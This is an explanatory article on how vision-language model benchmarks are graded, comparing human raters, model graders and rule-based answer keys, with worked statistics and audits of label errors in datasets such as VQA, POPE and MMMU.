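# Grading vision-language models: human raters, model graders and answer keys compared on bias, cost and reliability

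## What has to be graded, and the three ways of grading it

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers and researchers compare VLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions about images such as photographs, charts and scanned documents. In a common task, visual question answering (VQA), the model answers a written question about an image. People can grade the answers, another model can grade them, or a fixed rule can compare them with correct answers that the benchmark's builder stored in advance. The choice affects what an evaluation costs, how well its scores would repeat on a second run, and sometimes which model scores highest.

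### What a benchmark consists of

Researchers at Stanford University and three other institutions assembled *VHELM* (2024), a suite that tested 22 VLMs on 21 existing datasets. Each item pairs a prompt (the image and the question) with a reference answer (a stored correct answer). A question may have several reference answers, which together form the answer key. A score also depends on the instructions the tester gives the model and on the procedure that turns each answer into a mark.

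Scoring can fail on very simple questions. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a photograph of a jet on a runway with the question "What airline is this?" The model answered "Air France", but the answer key had "Airfrance", written as one word, so the answer was marked wrong.

That result came from a string rule, a fixed procedure that compares the text of an answer with the key. Such rules usually clean up both texts first, for instance by removing capitals and punctuation, but they leave the space in "Air France". A builder can avoid the spelling problem by listing four airlines and asking for a letter. *VHELM* used multiple choice wherever it could, even turning plain yes/no questions into a choice between (a) and (b), so that an exact match with the key would be enough.

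A model grader is a language model or VLM that judges answers. Ye and colleagues used a text-only grader, DeepSeek-Chat, which received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer and had to decide whether the two answers meant the same thing. A difference in spacing doesn't affect that decision. But a text-only grader doesn't receive the photograph, so if an annotator (a person who writes questions or reference answers) had misread the jet's livery, the grader would compare answers against a wrong reference. An image-viewing grader also receives the photograph, so it can detect a wrong reference, though it can also misread the image.

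Raters are people who judge a model's answers. For *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) hired five raters per answer through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The raters saw the image and the question but no reference answers, so they could accept a good answer that no annotator had thought of. Mañas and colleagues regard human evaluation as the most reliable method for generative models, though costly and hard to scale. Raters still make mistakes. The researchers manually checked 400 answers that had scored low on exact matching but that at least four of the five raters had accepted, and attributed 8.25% of them to wrong human judgment.

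### The human work behind a key

A fixed rule gives a response the same grade every time, but that doesn't make the grade objective. The grade is only as good as the answer key, which people made. Annotators write the reference answers, and raters may also judge the models' responses. Scoring by rule removes the need for those raters, but it still depends on the annotators' work.

Writing an answer key takes many decisions, as the dataset that gave VQA its name shows. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) had crowd workers write three questions for each of about 250,000 images, asking for questions that any human could answer but that would stump a "smart robot". Ten other workers then answered each question. One answer would not have been enough, because "white", "tan" and "off-white" can all be right for the same object, and workers split between yes and no on some questions. The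 team chose to give full marks to any answer that at least three of the ten workers had given. A different threshold could have changed a model's score on the same answers.

Numerical answers require such decisions too. Chartography, a chart-reading benchmark from the data company Surge AI, is one of the vision tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. A candlestick chart and a contour map allow different degrees of precision, so experts used their judgment to decide how wide a range to accept for each answer. Checking whether a number falls inside that range then takes no judgment.

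A model grader still requires human work, because someone has to check whether it can be trusted. Ye and colleagues had people review 570 of DeepSeek-Chat's verdicts before relying on the rest.

### Bias and noise, scores and rankings

Grading errors matter in different ways depending on whether they lean. Noise is error that falls now one way and now the other, and it shrinks as the number of questions or repeated gradings grows. Bias is error that leans one way, and more data only measures the wrong value more precisely. For a given model,

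measured score = true score + bias + noise.

When a tester subtracts one model's score from another's, any bias that both scores share cancels out, so the ranking is right even though both scores are wrong. If the bias differs between the models, the measured gap between them is wrong by that difference.

Model graders can be noisy, giving the same answer different marks on different runs. *ESC* (2026) notes that MM-Vet's creators recommend having GPT-4 score everything on the benchmark, which has free-form answers, five times and averaging the scores. Averaging reduces noise but doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, because the bias affects all five scores.

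Fixed rules have no moods, but they can be badly biased. A striking case comes from *Learning to Look* (2026), which tested a pretrained model on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images. The standard software had to find the chosen option in the model's reply, and counted the answer as wrong whenever it could not. The model reasoned at length before answering, and it scored 0.089, less than random guessing would earn. With better extraction rules, which the researchers applied to the saved outputs of every model, the score rose to 0.551. Not a word of the outputs had changed. (MMMU's official procedure, which *ESC* reproduces, has a random fallback instead, so there even a rule adds some noise.)

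A rule can also disadvantage particular models for reasons unrelated to language. In BenchCAD, a model writes code to rebuild a machine part from pictures, and the score is the overlap in volume between the rebuilt part and the original. Anthropic noticed that the grading code accepted one type of software object but failed on another type with equivalent geometry. Models like GPT-5.5 tended to produce the second type. The public version of the benchmark now includes a fix.

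How much does this matter for comparisons? Ye and colleagues offer the best numbers here. They took about 37,000 answers that the official rules of six short-answer benchmarks had rejected, from six VLMs, and gave them to the text-only grader. On ST-VQA, which is about text in everyday scenes, the grader's corrections raised the four open-weight models by between 7.5 and 10.8 points:

| Model | Official ST-VQA score | After the audit | Change |
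|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 84.3 | 91.8 | +7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 75.8 | 85.6 | +9.9 |
| Gemma3 | 71.6 | 82.4 | +10.8 |
| Llama-3.2 | 70.2 | 78.7 | +8.5 |

(Discrepancies of a tenth of a point are due to rounding.) On this test, the corrections leave the ranking unchanged but alter the gaps between models. Gemma3's lead over Llama-3.2 grows from 1.4 points to 3.7, and InternVL3's lead over Gemma3 shrinks from 12.7 to 9.4. On TextVQA, a similar test, Llama-3.2 officially led InternVL3 by 84.0 to 82.7, but trailed it by a tenth of a point after the audit. The corrections can only raise scores, because the grader checked only rejected answers. Wrong answers that the rules had accepted still counted as correct.

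Some claims depend on correct absolute scores. According to Vals AI, a company that runs model evaluations, the leading models have slightly passed the top of the human range on MMMU, where experts in the original study scored between 76.2% and 88.6%. Miscounting correct answers by a few points could move a model across that line. Rankings at the top are also delicate because the scores are so close. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page puts GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88% on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. The test has 1,730 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. At 89% accuracy, the choice of questions alone produces a standard error of about 0.75 points, before any grading error, so a one-point gap means little.

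### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually measure a grader's reliability by having two or more graders judge the same answers and checking how often they agree. The simplest measure, percent agreement, overstates reliability when most answers deserve the same verdict, because two people who both say "correct" nearly every time will agree nearly every time, whether or not they look at the image.

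Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement that chance would produce. If p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>).

Suppose two raters agree on 90% of answers and each calls 80% of them correct. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "correct" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the answers and both would say "wrong" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. If each rater had called 95% of the answers correct, chance agreement would have been 0.905, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa just below zero.

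Ye and colleagues repeated their audit with a different text-only grader, from Moonshot. It agreed with the original grader, DeepSeek-Chat, on 89.5% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.760. DeepSeek-Chat's kappa against the majority verdict of the human reviewers was higher, at 0.917. The disagreements between the two graders hardly affected the totals. Each grader accepted some of the answers that the official rules had rejected, and the shares they accepted had a correlation of 0.999 across the six benchmarks. Both graders' results therefore support the same conclusions about where those rules undercount correct answers.

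Human raters and a model grader can give similar average marks while disagreeing about individual answers, because one grader's generous marks can cancel its harsh ones. In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026), three human annotators and a model grader, Gemini-3-pro, marked answers on a scale from 0 to 5. For Gemini-2.5, the average marks from the people and the model grader mostly fell between 3.8 and 4.5, but these averages don't show how closely they agreed on individual answers.

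Cohen's kappa compares two graders at a time, while Krippendorff's alpha can be used with any number of graders and with missing judgments. Alpha can also count a near miss on a scale as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is interpreted much like kappa. Mañas and colleagues got an alpha of 0.62 with five raters per answer, after discarding low-quality work. They called this relatively low and attributed it to ambiguous questions and answers. That is plausible, but alpha alone doesn't show whether disagreement comes from ambiguous questions or careless raters.

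Rank correlation measures how similarly two methods order the same models or answers, from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). Kendall's tau is the number of pairs the two methods order alike minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks. Among the four open-weight models on TextVQA, the audit swapped InternVL3 and Llama-3.2. Five of the six pairs keep their order, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67, while rho is 0.80. Both coefficients drop this far after one swap between near-equal models because there are only four models to rank. A high rank correlation is good evidence for a ranking, but it is not evidence that the scores are right. On ST-VQA, both coefficients are 1 because no models changed places, even though the official rule had scored every model at least 7.5 points too low.

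### From string matching to mixed methods

Agrawal and colleagues chose question answering in 2015 partly because it was easy to grade. Image captions were hard to score automatically, whereas 89% of the answers in their dataset were a single word and could be graded by comparing strings. They also offered a multiple-choice version with 18 options. Later datasets on scene text, documents and charts also compared strings, which Ye and colleagues think suited models that produced short labels far better than later ones. In 2023, with models now writing whole sentences, MMMU relied mainly on multiple choice, while MM-Vet had GPT-4 grade free answers. Mañas and colleagues tested language models as graders against human raters in the same year. By 2024 VHELM used multiple choice for all but four of its scenarios, and Prometheus-Vision, a VLM trained to grade, provided the main score for three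 of those four.

Model reports from 2026 mix the methods. In Anthropic's September system card, Chartography and BenchCAD use computed scores. GDP.pdf tests models on professional documents and has a list of conditions for each task. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.7 to decide which conditions an answer met, while Surge AI, which made the benchmark, uses Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic thus had a Claude model grade other Claude models, which could bias the scores if graders favor models from the same family. OSWorld 2.0, where the model operates a computer from screenshots, awards points at checkpoints and uses Claude Opus 4.8 for tasks that need a model grader. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% when only completed tasks counted. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 came second and third under both scoring rules.

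Google uses multiple choice for one of its main vision scores. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash model evaluation* reports an MMMU-Pro score averaged over two settings, one with ten written options and one in which the question is part of the image. Academic papers increasingly combine rule-based matching with a model grader. *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of information-rich images, first applies deterministic matching and sends only the answers that fail to a text-only GPT-6-Astra. This reduces the number of grader calls and would allow "Air France" to be accepted after matching rejects it, but GPT-6-Astra is also one of the 25 models being tested.

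Comparisons between companies' models also depend on who did the grading. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* takes most scores for rival models from the rivals' own reports, and Anthropic generally does the same or uses public leaderboards. In Anthropic's BenchCAD chart, the Claude scores come from Anthropic's own version of the test, run on 1,000 of the 17,900 files, while the GPT-5.6 Sol score comes from OpenAI and covers the full set.

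## Writing the answer key and finding its errors

To create an answer key, a benchmark's makers have to decide who writes the questions, who answers them, how many answers to collect, what to do when answers conflict and which questions to throw out. Benchmarks differ on each of these decisions.

### From question to stored answer

Agrawal and colleagues paid crowd workers to think up the questions for VQA. The VizWiz dataset used questions that blind people needed answered. They photographed things with their phones and recorded questions about them, and crowd workers supplied the answers later. Other benchmarks reuse existing questions. For *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark covering many academic disciplines, software digitized the source documents and five native speakers checked the output against the original pages. POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the picture,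 generates its questions from a template ("Is there a dog in the image?") and takes the answers from an older photo dataset's labels.

Collecting ten answers per question, as VQA did, is expensive (the dataset has about ten million answers), but it shows how much people agree. A builder who stores only the most common answer loses that information. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, calls the stored answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten annotators gave it. In VQA v2, the dataset's second edition, 41,201 of the 214,354 validation questions (19%) have a disputed answer. On each of these, at least six of the ten annotators would have failed a test that accepted only the stored answer, though VQA's own three-annotator rule is less strict.

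*VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, used fewer people and a stricter rule. Three native speakers checked each answer independently, and the team accepted it only if all three agreed. Otherwise, they discussed the case and went back to the source document. This works for questions that a source document can settle, but not for whether a shirt is tan or off-white. Forcing a consensus there would mark other defensible answers wrong.

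Some questions should be removed from the benchmark. KMMMU's annotators discarded a question if essential parts of the image were missing or illegible. Ambiguous questions are harder to catch, since someone who reads a question one way may never notice the other reading. Finding them takes several people answering separately.

### Why people give different answers

*Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari, 2019) covers 44,955 questions whose ten answers were not all identical, 29,921 from VizWiz and 15,034 from VQA v2. Five crowd workers looked at each question with its image and answers, and ticked all that applied from a list of nine reasons why answers might differ.

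| Reason | What causes the difference |
|---|---|
| Low-quality image | The photo is too small or blurred to make out |
| Answer not present | The photo is good but doesn't show what the question asks about, so people guess |
| Invalid question | There is no proper question |
| Difficult question | Answering takes expertise or great effort, such as counting a field full of sheep |
| Ambiguous question | The image and question together allow more than one reading |
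| Subjective question | The answer is an opinion, for instance about beauty or fashion |
| Synonyms | People use different words for one idea, such as "round" and "circular" |
| Granularity | People give different amounts of detail, such as "plane" and "Boeing" |
| Spam | Someone answers an easy question carelessly |

The researchers counted a reason if at least two of the five workers had ticked it. By that measure, ambiguity applied to 81.3% of the questions, synonyms and granularity to roughly 70% each, and spam to 1.1%. The percentages add up to far more than 100% because most questions had several reasons, typically three. The two datasets differed mainly in image quality, which was a problem for 23.8% of the VizWiz questions but only 2.6% of those from VQA v2, and in difficulty, which affected about 3% of the VizWiz questions and 12% of those from VQA v2.

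These are shares of the questions on which people had already disagreed, and two workers out of five is a lenient threshold. Even so, spam was rare, so a builder can't get rid of much disagreement by hiring more careful workers. Synonyms and ambiguous questions are common causes. Builders can cover synonyms by adding reference answers, but they need to rewrite ambiguous questions. For example, "Where are the baby elephants?" drew the answers "right", "on the grass" and "next to mom and dad", all of which are fair.

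Answers that look like synonyms may describe different things in the picture, so the builder has to look at it before merging them. *VQA Therapy* (2023) recorded which region of the image each answer referred to, for questions with the same reason labels. When the answers referred to different regions, the common labels were ambiguity, synonyms and granularity.

The same gaps in the key also lower models' scores. Mañas and colleagues sorted the 400 low-scoring answers that their raters had accepted, placing some in more than one category. The question had several valid answers in 34.25% of cases, the model gave more or less detail than the references in 27.75%, and the answer was a synonym of a reference in 21%. In 18%, the question was too broad or simply bad, or the reply was too generic.

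Annotators can also agree because they come from the same place. Bhattacharya and colleagues admitted only workers in the United States, to make sure they spoke good English. Ten Americans might all give the same name for a dish that people elsewhere call something else, and their agreement would make the answer look certain. KMMMU and VMMU avoided this problem by using native speakers, but their groups were small and fairly uniform. KMMMU's five annotators all had at least a bachelor's degree, and VMMU's were all co-authors of the paper, aged 20 to 30.

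### Answers that the question gives away

An answer key can be correct in every entry and still let a model score well by guessing. People who write questions while looking at a photo tend to ask about what is in it, so they ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" when they can see one. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) measured the effect on the first VQA dataset. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a", without reading the rest or looking at the image, scored 87%.

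The answers have to vary for each question separately. If "yes" and "no" were equally common only across the dataset as a whole, a model could still learn that "Is there a clock" goes with "yes" (98% of the time) and "Is the man standing" with "no" (69%).

Goyal and colleagues therefore kept each question and looked for a second image with a different answer. A worker saw the question, the original answer and the 24 photos most similar to the original, as measured by an image-recognition network. The worker picked a photo for which the question still made sense but the answer changed. For "What is the woman doing?" the new photo had to show a woman. Ten more workers answered the question about the new photo, and their most common answer became the stored answer for that photo. A model that ignores the image can't tell the two cases apart, so if it gives the same answer to both, it gets one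 wrong.

For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable photo among the 24. For example, few photos show a banana that isn't yellow, so "What color is the banana?" is hard to match with a photo that changes the answer. In about 9% of cases, the most common of the ten new answers was the same as for the original photo, either because people disagreed or because the worker who chose the new photo had made a mistake.

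The new questions lowered scores by about as much for a model without images as for one with them. A language-only model trained on the old dataset fell from 48.2% on the old questions to 41.4% on the new ones. The winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, which did use the images, fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. After training on the full new dataset, the winner recovered to 59.1%, but the language-only model reached only 43.0%. The lead from using the images grew from 12.2 points to 16.1.

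A score of 43% without the image means that many questions can still be guessed. *DatBench* (2026), from the data company DatologyAI, reports that models could answer over 70% of the VQA v2 questions without seeing the image. With 27 models trying each question, some of those correct answers must be luck, but models can also guess from what is typical, such as that most toilets in photographs are white. Multiple-choice questions can be even easier to guess because the options may contain clues.

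### Lopsided errors in POPE

POPE shows how wrong labels can reorder models. It uses 500 photos from MSCOCO, a dataset whose annotators had searched every photo for 80 kinds of object. Each photo gets three questions about objects labeled in it and three about objects that aren't. The "no" questions come in three versions, which cover random objects, the objects most frequent in the dataset, and objects that often appear alongside those in the photo. The 1,500 "yes" questions are the same in every version.

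In *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people went through the photos again and agreed on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question. Of the old "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% ambiguous. Of the "no" labels, averaged over the versions, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. Most of the wrong "yes" labels involved lookalikes or related objects, such as a scooter labelled "motorcycle" or parsley labelled "broccoli". The wrong "no" labels came from things that are easy to overlook, such as people behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. Wrong "no" labels made up only 0.3% of the version with random objects, since an object picked at random is rarely in the photo. Teddy bears were among the ambiguous cases because whether one counts as a "bear" depends on the definition, and the MSCOCO annotators had not been consistent.

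Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. POPE's main measure is F1, which counts true positives (TP, a "yes" where the key has "yes"), false positives (FP, a "yes" where the key has "no") and false negatives (FN, a "no" where the key has "yes"):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The table gives the average over the three versions for six of the models, with the rank among all 17 in brackets.

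| Model | Share of "yes" answers on POPE | F1, old labels | F1, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1 (1) | 91.3 (10) |
| Ovis2-8B | 45.5% | 90.0 (2) | 94.1 (3) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9 (3) | 94.2 (1) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7 (4) | 91.1 (12) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7 (12) | 94.1 (2) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4 (14) | 92.9 (4) |

The models that answered "yes" most readily lost places. To see why, suppose first that the errors had been even, with the same share *e* of wrong labels among the "yes" and the "no" questions, and that models made no more mistakes on those questions than on others. A model with true accuracy *A* would match a sound label when it was right and a wrong label when it was mistaken:

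measured accuracy = (1 − *e*)*A* + *e*(1 − *A*) = ½ + (1 − 2*e*)(*A* − ½).

With 5% of labels wrong, a true accuracy of 90% would appear as 86%, and a true accuracy of 80% as 77%. All the scores move toward 50% by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

An average version of POPE had about 140 wrong "yes" labels but only about 25 wrong "no" labels. A model that always answered "yes" would have gained 140 marks it didn't deserve and lost 25 that it did. Less extreme models got a smaller bonus. Under the old labels, Ovis2-4B had 206 false negatives, many of them for answering "no" about objects that were absent or open to dispute. The new labels reduced that to 56. InternVL2.5-26B had a smaller drop, from 98 to 12, because it had more often agreed with the faulty labels. The average number of false positives hardly changed for either model. Small changes in score were enough to alter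 the ranking, since only 1.3 points had separated the first model from the tenth.

In the version with random objects, about half of the models' hallucinations had counted as correct answers under the old labels. Under the new labels, false positives almost doubled for most models, and InternVL2.5-26B's rose from 60 to 111.

*SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) used the new RePOPE labels to check a system in which a small VLM answers first and a larger one steps in when needed. On POPE, the small model answered 3,899 questions with high confidence from a single view of the whole image. The old key marked 234 of these answers wrong. Under the new labels, 137 of the 234 were right, 41 belonged to ambiguous questions, and 56 were real errors. Accuracy on the 3,899 questions rose from 94.0% to 98.0%. About three quarters of the supposed errors were therefore not clear mistakes by the model, but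 that share is probably too high for a model's mistakes in general, because key errors are most likely to turn up among confident answers. The 234 cases may also include the same "yes" question up to three times, once for each version of POPE.

Faulty labels had also made the system's reliability score, which is meant to rank right answers above wrong ones, look worse. With one of the two larger models that Ding and Zhang tried, correcting the labels raised the score's measured ranking accuracy from 80.5% to 89.6%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The answers and their reliability scores did not change.

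### What audits of other benchmarks have found

Error rates from different audits are hard to compare because the auditors chose the questions in different ways. *SAFIRE* (2026), a benchmark about fire and smoke, reports that people checked 2,800 of its multiple-choice questions and found errors in 12.9%. Models scored 1.3 to 5.4 points higher on the corrected subset than on the full benchmark, in broadly the same order. Some of that rise may have occurred because the questions in the subset were easier.

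Many auditors save effort by starting with questions that every model gets wrong. Guo tested how well this works on ImageNet, a photo-classification dataset whose 50,000 validation images people have relabeled twice. By the newer relabeling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers missed, the share was 61%. The relation behind this is

share wrong among missed images = π*c* / *f*,

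where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, *c* the share of wrongly labeled images that all the models miss, and *f* the share of all images that they all miss. With π at 11.1% and *f* at 3.8%, *c* works out at about 21%. For correctly labeled images the corresponding share is under 2%. So the method is an efficient way to find errors, but it leaves about four in five of them undiscovered.

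VQA v2 shows a similar pattern, although a disputed answer may still be right. When one of six VLMs failed a question, the stored answer was disputed in 44% of cases (the median across models). When all six failed, it was disputed in 66%. Building a "hard" benchmark from what current models miss therefore risks concentrating errors in the answer key. In ImageNet-Hard, which was built this way, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A also started from a model's failures, but people then selected clear photos of single objects. In a blind check of 200 of its images, an annotator could decide on 140 and found 10% of those mislabeled, about the same as in ImageNet itself.

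Even an error rate of 32% can have little effect on scores, depending on how the errors are corrected. When Guo added the newly found labels to ImageNet-Hard's accepted answers, the best model rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Under a stricter correction, which counted only objects that people had found in the image and dropped images without any usable label, the best model rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. It gained marks for correct answers missing from the old labels but lost marks for naming things that weren't in the image. The rankings before and after this correction had a Kendall's tau of 0.93, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

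DatBench audited more familiar VLM benchmarks. It gave GPT-5.2 the questions that all its models had failed, along with the stored answers, and discarded any question that GPT-5.2 judged ambiguous, wrongly labeled or too low in resolution. This removed 24.3% of MMMU-Pro, 17.2% of ChartQA Pro (a set of difficult questions about charts) and 42.07% of the spatial-reasoning questions, the last mostly because of poor resolution.

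These figures probably overstate the error rates. DatBench screened questions with small models, of at most ten billion parameters, and discarded any that were in doubt. The best current models score 89% on MMMU-Pro, so they disagree with its key on only 11% of questions. If DatBench used the same questions, those models give the key's answer on at least half of the ones it discarded. Model reviewers can also miss errors. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to check labels. On ImageNet images chosen because models had failed on them, 86% of the labels that both reviewers called wrong were wrong, and the pair caught 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, they caught one of the 14 wrong labels that the annotator had found.

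Deleting questions that every model failed also raises those models' scores without changing their order, because each model keeps its marks while the total available shrinks. Removing 24.3% of a test this way turns a score of 50% into 66%.

Agreement among models can also help find errors in the key. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, looked at three models' answers to the 1,500 questions of MMStar, a four-option benchmark. On 134 questions, or 8.9%, all the readable answers agreed on an option that wasn't the one in the key. Some of these could be mistakes the models share, since two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the questions. The researchers treat the 134 as candidates for people to review. An early version of their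 software had filled in missing answers from the key, which cut the count to 12.

*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected edition of a benchmark on long documents, relied on questions that one system had answered confidently and got wrong. Its makers acknowledge that the whole benchmark's error rate is still unknown, because only a random sample could establish it. They also list about 95 entries from counting and listing tasks that they left unchanged because, although a capable system disagreed with the key, they couldn't prove the key wrong.

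### Checking a key before release

The most reliable check is to have two people label every question independently, without seeing the stored answer or any model's output. One person isn't enough. Guo's annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels (29%) in a set with known answers, though without rejecting any correct ones. If a second person missed the same share independently, both would miss only about 8%. In practice the share would be higher, because two people can make the same mistake, such as taking a scooter for a motorcycle. If the budget doesn't cover the whole benchmark, the builder can still estimate the error rate from a random sample. With 400 questions and a true rate of 10%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. The builder should report the rate separately for each kind of answer, since an overall average would have hidden the imbalance in POPE.

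The form needs an "ambiguous" option. Without one, Neuhaus and Hein's annotators would have had to choose "yes" or "no" for about 200 of POPE's 1,500 "yes" questions that were ambiguous. The builder can then rewrite such a question, accept several answers or drop it. If many items are ambiguous, an audit can give only a wide range for the error rate. Guo's annotator couldn't decide on 60 of the 200 images from ImageNet-A, so the true share of wrong labels there could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

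The next step is to review the questions that strong models all miss. *MMGist* (2026), a general VLM benchmark, has a workable routine for this. It flagged questions that all 12 test models failed, as well as those where the majority answer contradicted the key, the models were split, or software often couldn't extract an answer. Five VLMs from different companies reviewed each flagged question, saw one another's verdicts and voted again. Questions that at least three VLMs agreed had a problem went to people, who confirmed and removed 1,569 of them.

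A review of this kind can't replace double labeling, because it finds only labeling errors that none of the models repeated. On POPE, one version of InternVL2.5-26B failed 61 of the 1,500 questions labeled "yes", so a search for questions that all 17 models failed could have found at most 61 of the roughly 140 wrong "yes" labels.

A benchmark corrected after release needs a new name, or people will compare scores from different answer keys. *JMMMU-Pro* (2025) fixed two faulty questions in an older Japanese benchmark, changed the method for reading models' answers, and called the result JMMMU-verified-2025-12. Testers who kept the models' answers can regrade them without running the models again, as Ding and Zhang did with the RePOPE labels.

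## Yes/no and multiple-choice questions

A closed question limits the model to a few answers, such as "yes" and "no" or four lettered options. The answer key needs only a word or letter per question, and a program can grade the replies. *Kaleidoscope* (2025), a benchmark of exam questions in many languages, uses multiple choice partly because string-matching rules often reject correct answers that are worded differently. Benchmark builders still have to decide how to find the chosen option in a long reply, how to allow for lucky guesses, and how to order, label and write the options.

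### Finding the chosen option

Models often reply with a long explanation, or with the text of an option, instead of just its letter. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 3,217 questions with two to four options each, first used a program to look for an option letter in the reply. If the program found none, GPT-4 received the question, the options and the reply, and returned the letter of the closest option, or "Z" if none was close.

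The second step made the most difference for models that were poor at following instructions. The program found a letter in only 64.8% of VisualGLM-6B's replies, and adding GPT-4 raised that model's accuracy from 39.9% to 63.1%. OpenAI's GPT-4v gained 3.6 points. As a check, volunteers picked the options by hand for about 420 replies in which the program had found no letter, and GPT-4's choices matched theirs on 91.5%. If that rate holds for every model, their choices would differ on about 0.7% of GPT-4v's replies and 3% of VisualGLM-6B's.

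Under this scheme, "Z" counts as wrong. *SAW-Bench* (2026), a test of situated awareness, instead has the extraction model pick a random letter when no option fits. With four options, a random letter is right a quarter of the time, so a model with 10% unreadable replies gains about 2.5 points. Refusals also need a rule. GPT-4v declined to answer 1.8% of MMBench questions, and 74% of those it refused were about recognizing celebrities. Counting all its refusals as correct would have raised its score from 74.3% to 76.2%.

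A strict rule for extracting answers can greatly lower a model's score. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on six video benchmarks. The official scoring code for one of them, QBench-Video, accepts only a bare letter, but the model put the letter in parentheses in 562 of its 868 replies in a run without the videos. It scored 17.3% with that code and 50.8% when a more lenient extractor was applied to the same replies. Random guessing would have scored 37.3%, and a score so far below chance usually means the extraction is faulty.

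### Correcting for guessing

A model that picks at random among *k* options gets 1/*k* of the questions right. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *p* of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its expected score *s* is *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*, and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*s* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

Corrected for guessing, a score of 55% on four-option questions becomes (0.55 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.40. The model knew 40% of the answers and guessed a quarter of the other 60% correctly. The same 55% becomes 10% on yes/no questions and 50% on ten-option questions. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with a chance agreement of 1/*k* for questions with *k* options.

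If every question has the same number of options, the correction for guessing does not change the ranking, because it applies the same linear formula to every score. It helps when a tester compares benchmarks with different numbers of options or wants to know how far above chance a model is. The correction also increases the standard error by a third with four options and doubles it with two.

Models can have partial knowledge of an answer. A model that rules out two of the four options and guesses between the other two will be right about half the time, and the formula treats it as knowing a third of those answers.

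On yes/no questions, a model may also lean toward one answer. If the key has equal numbers of each, a model that always says "yes" scores 50%, which the correction reduces to zero. If 60% of the answers in the key are "yes", the same model keeps 20% after the correction. F1, the main measure in POPE, rewards this behavior more. On a balanced key, always answering "yes" earns an F1 of 0.67, compared with about 0.50 for coin tosses. Wrong labels can also raise the score of a model that leans toward one answer, as RePOPE showed. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, checks for such a lean by showing the model the image without the question and asking only for a "yes" or "no".

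### Rotating the options

Models that don't know the answer may favor certain letters or positions. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) had three small VLMs match photographs of birds, cars, food and other subjects to one of four descriptions. Their 63,894 questions came in three levels of difficulty, with the correct answers spread evenly over the four positions. They also ran the questions with the labels reversed, D to A, to separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position.

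On easy questions, LLaVA-v1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2.5-8B each chose the answer letters about equally often. On hard bird questions, where the wrong descriptions closely resembled the right one, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose "A" nearly three times as often as it should have, wherever "A" stood in the list. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's choices depended on both letter and position, while InternVL2.5-8B's stayed fairly balanced. Newer and larger models may be mostly free of this bias. When Piercy and colleagues shuffled the options, Gemini 3.6 Flash's score changed by at most 1.3 points on any of the six benchmarks.

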